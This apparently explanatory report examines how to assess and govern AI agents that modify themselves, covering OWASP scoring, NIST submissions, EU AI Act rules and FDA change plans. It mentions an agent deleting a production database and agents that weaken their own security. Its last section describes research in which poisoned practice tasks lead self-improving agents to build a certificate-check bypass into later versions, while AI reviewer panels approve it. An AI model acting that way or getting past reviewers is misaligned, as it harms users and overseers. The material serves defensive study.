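A common defence is a version pin, a rule that the agent may use only one named version of a tool. LatticeFlow AI, a company that turns OWASP's list into specific controls, includes version pins among them. A pin stops a supplier from swapping in a malicious update. But an agent that writes its own tools is also the supplier, and a pin would block its improvements too. The pin offers no protection if the agent can change it. If only a person or a separate program can change it, the pin becomes an acceptance gate, and someone still has to decide what a new tool must do to pass.

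The entry on unexpected code execution (ASI05) covers agents that run code nobody intended them to run. An agent that writes itself a tool generates code and runs it, so the usual defence, a sandbox, applies to self-modification too. The sandbox limits what the code can do on the first run. If the agent then saves the code as a tool, the code may run again months later with access to different files, which a check made at the first run will not cover.

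Memory poisoning (ASI06) is the entry closest to the most common form of self-modification. In its launch post for the list, OWASP describes attacks that changed an agent's behaviour long after the original interaction. The post also illustrates the last entry, rogue agents (ASI10), with an incident at the software company Replit, whose coding agent deleted a customer's production database but did not change its own code.

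PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that this entry covers how an agent acts once its behaviour has diverged, whatever the cause. It includes agents that pursue hidden goals or copy themselves. Aikido, another security vendor, lists strict governance, sandboxing, behavioural monitoring and kill switches as defences. All of these still work on an agent that changes itself, as long as it cannot edit them. Monitoring is the hardest to apply because it detects departures from normal behaviour, and an agent that is meant to improve will depart from normal behaviour even when nothing is wrong.

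MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a similar limit. It is organised around what adversaries do, so it doesn't fit cases where an agent weakens its own security while trying to finish a task faster. It does include techniques for poisoning training data and an agent's stored context, which can help a developer work out how an attacker might steer an agent's changes. FDD asked for it to cover attacks on agents in more depth, including attacks on their reasoning and attacks that spread from one agent to another, but those additions would still deal only with attacks.

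### How much self-modification adds to a risk score

OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, has an explicit entry for self-modification. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The system starts from CVSS, the standard method of rating a software flaw from 0 to 10, and raises the rating according to how much freedom the agent has. An assessor gives each of ten factors a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and self-modification. OWASP then combines them as follows:

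uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

score = (B + uplift) × M

B is the CVSS base score and F is the sum of the ten factors. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists (the default) and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 if the developer's defences are weak, 0.83 if partial and 0.67 if strong and tested. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those of 9.0 or more are Critical.

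Suppose a coding agent has a flaw with a base score of 7.0, T is 0.97, and the nine factors other than self-modification add up to 6. The table shows the result for three levels of self-modification. In the last row, the agent has also modified itself to gain broader tools, long-term memory and links to many other agents, which raises three other factors from 0.5 to 1.

| What the agent can change | F | Score with weak defences | Score with strong defences |
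|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 8.7 (High) | 5.9 (Medium) |
| Its own prompts and settings | 6.5 | 8.9 (High) | 6.0 (Medium) |
| Its tools or control flow | 7.0 | 9.0 (Critical) | 6.1 (Medium) |
| The same, after it has widened its own access | 8.5 | 9.5 (Critical) | 6.3 (Medium) |

With weak defences, full self-modification adds 0.29 to the score before rounding. In general, it adds 0.1 × (10 − B) × T × M, where B is the flaw's base score. This amount can never exceed one point, and it shrinks as the flaw gets more severe. For a flaw with a base score of 9.4, it is less than 0.06.

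A small addition to the score can still matter, because OWASP tells assessors to ignore differences within a severity band and act on differences between bands. Here, self-modification moves the flaw from High to Critical. It also raises the band in one of OWASP's own examples, in which an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant. That flaw has a base score of 2.1 and a final score of 7.1 (High). Without the self-modification factor, the final score would be 6.3 (Medium).

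The formula's main weakness is that it treats self-modification as one factor among ten, although an agent that can modify itself may be able to change the other nine, as well as its defences. Strong defences lower the score in the third row from 9.0 to 6.1, a drop about ten times as large as the increase from self-modification. If the agent later disabled those defences and widened its access, the same flaw would score 9.5 instead of 6.1. The assessor's initial score would not reflect this possibility. A better rule would be to score such an agent as if it had already made every change it has permission to make.

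The scoring guide also gives very different agents the same score. An agent gets the full point if it can alter its tools or control flow, or if it can "generate/execute code", which almost every coding agent does, including those that never touch their own software. The factor's definition mentions code, prompts and tool configurations but not weights, so a customer-service model that retrained every night on its conversations, and had no other way to change, could score zero on it.

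OWASP's examples do not apply the factor consistently either. In one, an agent gets the full point for self-modification although it only reads false documents that an insider planted in a database it consults. OWASP describes self-modification as especially important for supply chain risk, but scores it zero in its worked supply chain example. Two careful assessors could easily score the same agent differently. OWASP describes its value of 0.67 for strong defences as provisional, and the self-modification factor needs revision at least as much.

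The AIVSS triggers for scoring an agent again include new tools, models, memory stores or connections to other systems, as well as new kinds of attack and scheduled reviews. An agent that writes its own tools would therefore need a new assessment for each one. OWASP expects security staff, developers and risk officers to take part in assessments, and wants a committee to approve high-risk agents before release. These people could not review every new tool, so software would have to do the scoring and decide which changes people should see.

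### What respondents asked NIST for

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Many also wanted continuous monitoring with rollback, and limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Several pointed out that adaptive attacks get past model-level defences more than 90% of the time, so a developer cannot count on the model to refuse.

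Enforcement outside the model suits agents that retrain their weights, because the limits stay the same whatever the model learns. It is less certain to work on agents that edit their harness. In its submission, Anthropic (2026) divides an agent system into the model, its tools, the harness and the environment. It calls the harness the natural place for logs and checks, because every action passes through it. That is good advice for a harness written by engineers, but an agent that can rewrite its harness may also be able to rewrite the logging. The checks then have to go in the environment, where Anthropic already recommends putting the hard limits on files and network access.

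Anthropic also describes how agents damage their own memory without an attacker. An agent may save a mistaken inference or an outdated fact and treat it as settled from then on. An attacker can cause the same damage by planting misleading text in a document that the agent will summarise. In both cases, the filters check the input long before the harmful action, and when the agent acts, it seems to be reasoning normally from its own notes. FDD cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that such planted instructions may be impossible to eliminate completely, because language models do not clearly separate instructions from data. If so, an agent that saves what it reads will sometimes save an attacker's instructions, so a standard needs rules for reviewing memory after the agent has written it.

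Many respondents wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, with permissions that a company can quickly revoke. This would help investigators trace an action to an agent, but it would not show whether the agent had changed, since a credential issued on Monday still works on Friday even if the agent has replaced half its tools. NIST's work on agent identity will be more useful to assessors if it ties a credential to a particular version of the agent as well as to a name.

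FDD came closest to asking for a process. It wants NIST to add minimum requirements for "agent change control" to two engineering standards, and wants federal buyers to insist on them. It also wants agencies to test an agent before first use and again after significant updates to the model or its configuration. It does not define "significant", so its proposal has the same difficulty with small changes as ETSI's advice on "major" updates. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, proposes a "risk budget" that limits an agent's total exposure over a long task, including steps that are harmless one at a time. NIST could apply the same idea to an agent's edits to itself, which might help with small changes.

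The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, criticised the existing frameworks more directly. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, argues that they assume a fixed attack surface, whereas an agent's behaviour can change with no change to its code. The submission asks for several controls that would apply to self-changing agents:

- an AI bill of materials, which lists every model, tool and outside component with its version
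- tamper-evident logs of the agent's plans and tool calls as well as its outputs
- a cap on how many new agents an agent can create without a person's permission
- monitoring systems that can shut an agent down themselves, since an alert may reach a person too late

A bill of materials would go out of date whenever the agent wrote a tool, so software would have to regenerate it after each change. It would still be useful, because an assessor could compare it with the baseline. Mallah also says that rollback is underdeveloped, mainly because nobody can recall a sent email or a settled payment. Restoring an earlier version of an agent is much easier than reversing the actions the agent has taken since.

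Agents are also harder to patch. The submission *Agent Security RFI* points out that an engineer can find and fix a faulty line in ordinary software, but nobody can do that with a model's weights. When a developer retrains a model to remove a flaw, or an agent tries to repair itself, the effects of that change therefore need testing too.

Not every respondent wanted detailed rules. Anthropic warned that prescribing designs now could lock in the wrong ones, and many trade associations asked for voluntary guidance. Wallsten and Oh Lam reply that voluntary NIST standards rarely stay voluntary in practice, because courts, insurers and government buyers start to rely on them. The risk of lock-in is a good argument against requiring a particular kind of harness or identity system, but a much weaker one against requiring someone to approve, test and record an agent's changes to itself, because a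 developer could do that with any design.

### A case the new documents leave open

In 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which offers guidance for companies that use agents. The first steps in a checklist based on it from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) are to inventory every agent in use, including what each one can access or modify, and then to review each agent's permissions. A company could also record in that inventory whether each agent can modify itself.

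In the earlier example, a law firm's agent writes a script overnight. If the script searches client files and the agent keeps it as a tool, the inventory would include the agent but might not include the script. OWASP's list would lead the firm to run the script in a sandbox and log its use. Under AIVSS, the new tool would be a reason to score the agent again, if anyone noticed it. A firm that did all this would be safer than one that relied on the vendor's original test report. But these precautions do not settle whether the firm or the vendor must approve the script, what tests it has to pass, or how many such scripts the agent may add before someone assesses it again as a whole.

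If the same agent also learned from the firm's lawyers by retraining its weights, the new documents would help even less. OWASP's scoring guide leaves weights out of its definition of self-modification, and version pins and code review do not show what a model has learned. The firm would have to depend on the general standards, with their release tests and advance notices, or write its own rules into its contract with the vendor.

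## When does a self-made change create a new system that must be assessed again?

EU law treats a product that changes enough after sale as a new product that needs a new assessment. The AI Act calls such a change a substantial modification. Roughly, an agent's change to itself qualifies if the first assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The test applies regardless of who or what made the change, but it suits a single large change much better than hundreds of small ones.

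### Which agents the test covers, and from when

The test applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI in products such as medical devices, and AI intended for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares nine kinds of agent and finds that the classification depends on what an agent is for, not how it is built. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a coding agent with the same architecture normally has only transparency duties under the Act. The test would therefore not apply to Cursor's Composer in ordinary use.

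The test is hard to apply to general-purpose agents for another reason. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, points out that these systems have not been through an initial conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether a product meets the legal requirements. An assessor therefore has no approved baseline to compare a later change with.

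The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the test. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An agent released in early 2027 could arguably end its own exemption by redesigning its harness. Its developer would not choose when this happened and might not notice.

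### The two conditions

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, sets out the test for changes made after a system goes on the market or into service. In short form:

substantial = unplanned AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

A change is "unplanned" if the provider, the company legally responsible for the system, did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. "Compliance" means meeting the high-risk requirements, which include rules on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

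It is unclear how much a change must affect compliance to require a new assessment. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of software architecture as an example. An agent that rewrites its own control flow changes its software architecture, so on this reading almost every such edit could require a new assessment. CERRE prefers a narrower reading that excludes routine updates. It draws on the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. The narrower reading is more workable because the broad one could require new assessments for ordinary bug fixes, although CERRE's members include companies that would pay for those assessments.

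An agent can start doing a different job without changing its intended purpose under the Act, which defines that purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. CERRE finds the Act's rule on changed purposes poorly suited to agents whose purpose in practice emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the Commission for guidance.

CERRE's main example is a recruitment tool that a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The table adapts this example so that the agent makes the changes itself, whereas people make most of them in the original.

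| What the agent does | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains on the past year's applications and stays within declared limits | No | The provider planned the change |
| Retrains in the same way, but its error rate for one group passes a declared limit | Yes | The result is outside the plan and affects compliance |
| Writes a tool that scores candidates' video recordings | Probably | The function is new and nobody has assessed it |
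| Starts ranking current staff for promotion | Probably, but open to dispute | The use has changed, but the provider's stated purpose has not |
| Lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist | Depends on the effect | The risk may shift although no code or training data has changed |

Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer doing a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. This keeps costs down, but it means the company that would pay for a new assessment usually makes the first decision about whether it needs one.

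Outside bodies also need a designation for the type of technology they assess. The European Union's 2026 amendments put agentic AI in a category of "emerging" technologies, separate from other systems that learn from their environment. A body designated to assess ordinary learning systems is therefore not automatically designated to assess learning agents.

### Changes planned in advance

Under the Act's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the system stays with its current user. But changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of the European Commission's *Annex 4* requires that documentation to include a detailed description of both these changes and the technical means of keeping the system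 compliant.

The more sensible reading of the Act's exception is that a provider can describe limits within which the system may change, without listing every change in advance. Nobody knows exactly what a learning system will learn, so requiring a full list would make the exception useless to the systems it was written for. CERRE also takes the view that changes resulting from learning in use can qualify if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

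This gives providers a reason to set the limits as wide as possible. A plan that allowed an agent to "write any tool it needs" would cover every tool the agent might write, but it would be too vague to assess because nobody could test them all. A plan is specific enough if an assessor can test the system at the limits the plan sets. For example, the recruitment tool's provider might declare that the weight given to work experience can vary between 20% and 40% of an applicant's score, and an assessor could test the tool at both extremes.

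Recital 128 also describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This fits a model that gets better at ranking applicants, but does not obviously fit an agent that gives itself a new function. The exception may therefore suit retrained weights better than self-written tools, even though tools are much easier to read than weights. A provider can use test scores to limit the effects of retraining, but a new tool may do something the existing tests do not measure.

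Even a planned change to one system can cause problems in others that depend on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery, a second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm levels on the ward. When the first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, the other two receive scores that mean something slightly different from the scores they were validated on. The ward alarms may then become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. None of the three systems has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Agents that consult other agents could have the same problem, and could have it more often.

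### How medicine and aviation handle planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the planned-change route. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The agency's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts:

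- a description of each planned modification, including whether software will apply it automatically and whether it will be the same on every device
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an impact assessment that covers the risks and benefits of each modification, how the modifications affect one another, and their combined effect

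An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications, and later highlighted that plan in its strategy for AI devices.

Annex IV of the AI Act requires a description of planned changes, but not a protocol or an assessment of their combined effect. The Commission could borrow both from the FDA. But the FDA's model is meant for a modest number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that keep the device within its intended use. A developer could write such a plan for a fixed retraining process like Composer's. It would be much harder for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents decided for themselves which features they lacked. A plan could have specified the tests each new feature had to pass, but not the features themselves.

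European aviation guidance is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze by the time of approval, and it excludes learning during operation. A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground and submit the new version as a design change. The caution is understandable, because a quick test after an update could not show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, as designers of large aircraft must. That standard is usually taken to mean less than one such failure per billion flight hours.

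Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. The 2026 amendments instead require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. They also move machinery to a similar arrangement, with new requirements due to apply by August 2028.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a provider reassesses its system whenever the system's safety score falls by at least one point from one version to the next. The system starts with a score of 95 and changes itself 100 times, losing 0.2 points each time. Its score falls to 75, but the provider never reassesses it because no single change lowers the score by a full point. If the system changed as often as Composer, this would take about three weeks.

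Let s₀ be the score at the first assessment and sₖ the score after *k* changes. The provider's rule is to reassess when

sₖ₋₁ − sₖ ≥ 1

A better rule compares each version with the original baseline:

s₀ − sₖ ≥ 1

Under this rule, the provider would reassess after the fifth change, when the score had fallen to 94. The rule works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the provider accepted 94 as the new baseline, then 93, and so on, it would reassess 20 times and the score would still end up at 75. The provider has to repair the loss, justify it, or set a minimum score that no later assessment can lower.

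Comparison with the original has other drawbacks. Test results vary by chance, so a strict limit causes false alarms. If a system passes about 90% of its tests and the provider draws a fresh set of 1,000 cases each time, a new version will score at least one percentage point below an identical original in nearly a quarter of comparisons. Larger test sets reduce the problem but take longer to run. The provider also has to keep the original in working order, because a fair comparison requires running any tests written later for new kinds of attack on both versions. A single average can also hide a serious decline in one area behind gains in others, so the provider needs a separate baseline for each property that matters.

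The AI Act does not clearly require providers to compare a changed system with the original, but it does not rule this out. Its definition of substantial modification refers to what the provider planned in the initial assessment, which suggests measuring from the original. But it also refers to "a change", which providers could read as allowing them to judge each update separately, much as they could under ETSI's advice on "major" updates. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it wants the Commission to weigh this against the extra work.

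The check could be part of the monitoring that the Act already requires after a system goes on sale. *Chapter IX*, a guide to these rules by the law firm Hannes Snellman, quotes the Act's introduction, which describes such monitoring as a way to deal with risks from systems that keep learning. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. If the template included a comparison with the original baseline, providers could adopt it without a change to the law.

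### The one-third criterion for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models that other companies build products on, have separate duties under the Act. Someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified version. According to Nannini and colleagues, under the Commission's guidelines a company takes on a provider's duties if its further training uses more than one-third of the original training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train the model. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could use a different criterion.

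Training compute is a poor measure of how much self-modification changes a system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents became far better at programming without using any training compute, and an agent that edits a few weights directly would use almost none. A company could also use a lot of compute on training that had little effect on security. An advantage of using compute as the criterion is that a developer can calculate it before training begins.

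The one-third threshold is also hard to apply to small, repeated changes. If a company retrained a model every night with 0.1% of the original compute, it would pass the threshold after 334 nights if the compute were added up, but never if each night counted separately.

### Cybersecurity duties while a system learns

Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, contains the requirements most likely to be affected when an agent changes itself. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. If the recruitment agent favours applicants who resemble past recruits, and managers mostly accept its suggestions, retraining on their decisions will reinforce that preference. An agent's memory can create the same kind of loop, because the agent later reads the notes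 it writes.

The article's cybersecurity rule requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This covers an attacker who poisons the data an agent learns from, but not an agent that removes its own security check to finish a task faster, because the agent is not a third party and may not be unauthorised. The provider would still have to consider the accuracy and robustness requirements. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions but conclude that both robustness and cybersecurity require resilience against disruptions to performance. On that view, a provider cannot ignore a decline in performance just because nobody attacked the system.

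CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 is meant to turn the cybersecurity rule into detailed specifications. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Nannini and colleagues report that prEN 18282 was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards bodies were aiming to finish the programme by the end of that year. The draft sensibly starts by treating open-ended code execution as a risk, but an agent that writes its own tools depends on that ability.

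Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. That act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, so it also applies to many agents that are not high-risk, including coding agents installed on a customer's computer. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

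The Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that affects compliance with its essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the product's intended purpose. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this one does not exclude planned changes and has no special rule for systems that learn. CERRE reports that draft Commission guidance narrows this difference by basing the test on whether an update brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Under the guidance, it also matters whether the update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. A self-written tool that accepts files from the internet could easily do both. A change that an agent's provider planned in advance might therefore be exempt under the AI Act but need a new assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act.

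*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) criticises the Cyber Resilience Act for assessing a product once and reconsidering that assessment only after a substantial modification, because attackers' tools improve even if the product stays the same. The paper cites data in which the median time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. It proposes continuous conformity checking using AI agents, a conclusion that suits the author's company, which develops such agents. The evidence about attackers is still relevant to self-changing agents, because the threats against an agent can change while it moves away from its assessed state, and a rule triggered only by modifications will miss those new threats.

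### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift", meaning behaviour that gradually moves away from what was tested in ways that cannot be traced, cannot currently satisfy the AI Act. The Act allows planned changes, and a provider could include drift in its plan, but this helps only if the provider can show that the system has stayed within the plan. The provider cannot show this without records of what changed or measurements of how the behaviour moved. It would also need evidence to argue that the changes were too small to matter. The conclusion is therefore correct for an agent that rewrites its memory and tools on customers' machines and keeps no logs.

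A learning agent may still meet the rules on planned changes, which require a description of the changes and a means of keeping the system compliant, but not a full explanation. If a company used Composer's training cycle for a high-risk product, it could trace drift by storing every checkpoint, recording the data behind it and comparing its scores with the original baseline, even though nobody could say why a particular weight had moved.

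Tests trace only the behaviour they measure, however. The recruitment agent's provider might check its treatment of men and women every night and never notice that it had begun to reject people who had taken time off work to care for relatives. A frozen model also has untested behaviours, but in a learning system they can get worse before anyone finds them. Some drift will therefore be untraceable in any agent that learns, and regulators will have to decide how much they can accept. They have a little time, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

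Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A plan could also use this inventory to limit self-modification. It could let the agent improve how it performs the listed actions, but require approval before the agent adds a new action or connects to a new system. The recruitment agent could then learn to read CVs more accurately on its own, but a person would have to approve its video-scoring tool. This limit would not catch harmful changes to existing actions, so the provider would still need the comparison with the baseline.

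### Who is the provider when the agent made the change?

An agent cannot be the provider, just as it cannot be ETSI's Developer, because the AI Act limits the role to people, companies, public authorities and other bodies. The provider is normally the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version, but this rule was written for changes made by a person or organisation.

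When a company runs the retraining itself, it remains the provider. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent modifies itself on a customer's computer. If the vendor sold the agent with self-modification switched on, the customer has only used the product as intended, and the vendor should stay responsible. A vendor that advertised a self-improving agent would also struggle to argue that it did not foresee such changes, since the Act counts promotional materials as evidence of a system's intended purpose.

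The answer may differ if the customer removed the vendor's restrictions on self-modification or gave the agent access to data and tools that the vendor had excluded. The customer has then arguably made the modification, even if the agent wrote the code. Responsibility would depend on who allowed the agent to make that kind of change. This is a reasonable reading, but the Act does not state it, and CERRE lists responsibility for agents' autonomous behaviour among the questions that need official guidance.

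Under the 2026 amendments, when a third party becomes the provider of a modified system, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must still give the new one technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If it does, a retailer whose general-purpose agent turned itself into a recruitment tool could have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needed to meet them.

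The vendor and the customer may both be unaware that this has happened. CERRE finds no direct duty in the AI Act for a third party to tell the original provider about a modification, and a vendor often cannot see how customers use its system. If the agent made the change itself, the customer may not know either. A vendor that expects to remain the provider therefore needs the agent to report its changes automatically, and its contract should state what happens to its responsibility as provider if the customer turns the reporting off.

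## Can an attack on one version pass to later versions?

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, once hid a security flaw in a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into a form computers can run. Nobody could find the flaw by reading the source code. He explained the trick in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it made that program accept an extra password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this. But the compiler was written in the language it compiled, so an older version had to compile each new one. Thompson therefore added a second change, which recognised the compiler's own source and put both changes into the new copy. He could then delete them from the source, and anyone who compiled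 the clean source with the altered compiler would still get an altered compiler.

The trick works because a compiled program can contain information that its source no longer does. In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer who wants the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the "vertical tab" character must first specify that the character is number 11. After that, the source can define the symbol as itself, because the compiled program already contains the number. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use code they cannot trust. However, comparing a compiler's output with that of an independently built one can expose this kind of flaw.

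A self-modifying coding agent is in a similar position to the compiler because its current version writes the next one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an attacker could use this to plant a flaw in future versions of an agent without directly editing the agent's code.

### An attack through the practice tasks

The experiments used three research systems that improve themselves by attempting a benchmark, studying the results and changing their own harness. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can write new tools for themselves. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) rewrites the instructions it gives its coding agent, and a panel of three AI reviewers considers each proposed change. In Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a "meta agent" edits the instructions of a "task agent" and can also edit its own. The underlying models'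 weights stayed fixed throughout.

The attacker in these experiments controls only the benchmark. A real attacker might publish a new benchmark and wait for someone to use it, or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one.

The main flaw was skipping certificate checks. A program that connects to a website over HTTPS normally checks a certificate to make sure that the site is genuine. If the program skips the check, someone who controls part of the network can impersonate the site and read or alter the traffic. Roesner and Kohno wrote five practice tasks that an agent could pass only by turning the check off, which is sometimes legitimate, for example on a company's internal test server. The clean version of the benchmark had the same tasks, but an agent could pass them with the check on.

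After 4 to 12 rounds of self-improvement, the evolved agent attempted ten new tasks three times each. The tasks involved ordinary public websites with valid certificates, and nothing in them hinted that the check was a problem. Each number in the table is the count of vulnerable solutions out of 30 in a separate run.

| System | Model | After poisoned practice tasks | After clean practice tasks |
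|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | Not run |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | Not run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

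In seven of the eleven poisoned runs, the evolved agent wrote the flaw into every solution, and in the other four it never did. None of the eight clean runs led to a vulnerable solution, so the models were not writing insecure code by habit. The 30 solutions from each run all come from the same evolved agent, so the poisoned runs are closer to eleven experiments than to 330. One or two runs per combination can show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

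The Darwin Gödel Machine's original prompt tells agents to propose general improvements and avoid changes that suit only particular tasks. Its developers wrote these instructions to prevent overfitting to a benchmark, without security in mind, but Roesner and Kohno found that the instructions also protected the system. In early trials with that prompt, no agent wrote the kind of tool that could carry the flaw. Roesner and Kohno then altered the prompt to encourage reusable code for recurring problems. Their hypothetical attacker could not have made that change, so they did not break the published system. SICA and Hyperagents have no such instructions, and the attack worked on them with their prompts unchanged.

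The choice of model also mattered, but an assessor could not easily use this. In one run, gpt-oss-120b wrote itself an unsafe tool and then never used it. Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, kept the certificate check on by default when it ran inside the Darwin Gödel Machine, but turned it off in every solution when it ran inside SICA or Hyperagents. An assessor who tested Sonnet 4.5 only in the Darwin Gödel Machine would have been misled about the other two harnesses.

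### Which flaws pass on, and who might notice

The evolved agents also wrote vulnerable solutions to tasks beyond those they had practised on. Roesner and Kohno gave them five larger tasks in which the web connection was incidental, such as installing a software package or looking up the coordinates of a city. When the task description mentioned HTTPS, 13 to 15 of each agent's 15 solutions were vulnerable. When the only clue was the web address, 10 to 15 were. The original agents produced no vulnerable solutions in either case.

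Other flaws passed on less reliably. One benchmark encouraged agents to skip the signature check on the digital tokens that websites use to identify users. In one run on each system, the altered Darwin Gödel Machine produced 43 vulnerable solutions out of 48, Hyperagents produced 35 and SICA produced 15. Another benchmark encouraged an unsafe way of loading configuration files, and two of the three systems adopted only a milder version of it. A hidden command that returned a whole database mostly failed to spread, because agents usually treated it as a peculiarity of the practice tasks. It appeared in new work after only one of the runs, in 12 of 30 solutions.

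The flaws that spread best were common shortcuts that the models had already learned and that left the finished program working normally. Ordinary functional tests will miss them, because a program that skips the certificate check still fetches the right page. But existing security scanners check for these shortcuts because they are well known. Roesner and Kohno expect conventional code analysis to easily catch agents that turn off the certificate check unconditionally, though they warn that attackers could choose subtler flaws.

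An assessor also has an advantage that Thompson's victims lacked, because these agents carried the flaw in readable tools and instructions, where someone who read the harness could have found it. They would still have had to read it suspiciously. With Sonnet 4.5, SICA's instruction to the coding agent was to provide a way to turn off the check "when needed", which sounds reasonable, but the agent then turned it off every time.

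SICA's reviewers read such instructions and did not block them. In the runs with Qwen3.5, all three panel members supported making the change universal and objected only to its complexity and gaps in its testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the part of the system that proposes changes labelled the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The panel asked for simpler wording, and the harmful instruction stayed in the final agent.

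Roesner and Kohno tried adding a reviewer to veto any change that raised a security issue. In the first round, the reviewer approved the change, partly because an agent that kept the check on would fail the benchmark, and half of the new solutions were then vulnerable. In the next round, it insisted that the agent try a verified connection first, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single experiment with one model, so it is weak evidence of how reliable such a reviewer would be. But it shows that this kind of acceptance gate can fail when the reviewer knows that a change raises the score and treats that as a reason to approve it. The researchers suggest, but did not test, having ordinary software enforce the veto regardless of benchmark results.

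Security-conscious wording in the task was not a reliable defence either. Agents contaminated with the token flaw behaved safely when a task had a name such as "authenticate_user", but the Hyperagents agent still turned off the certificate check in a task named "secure_fetch".

### Further improvement does not remove the flaw

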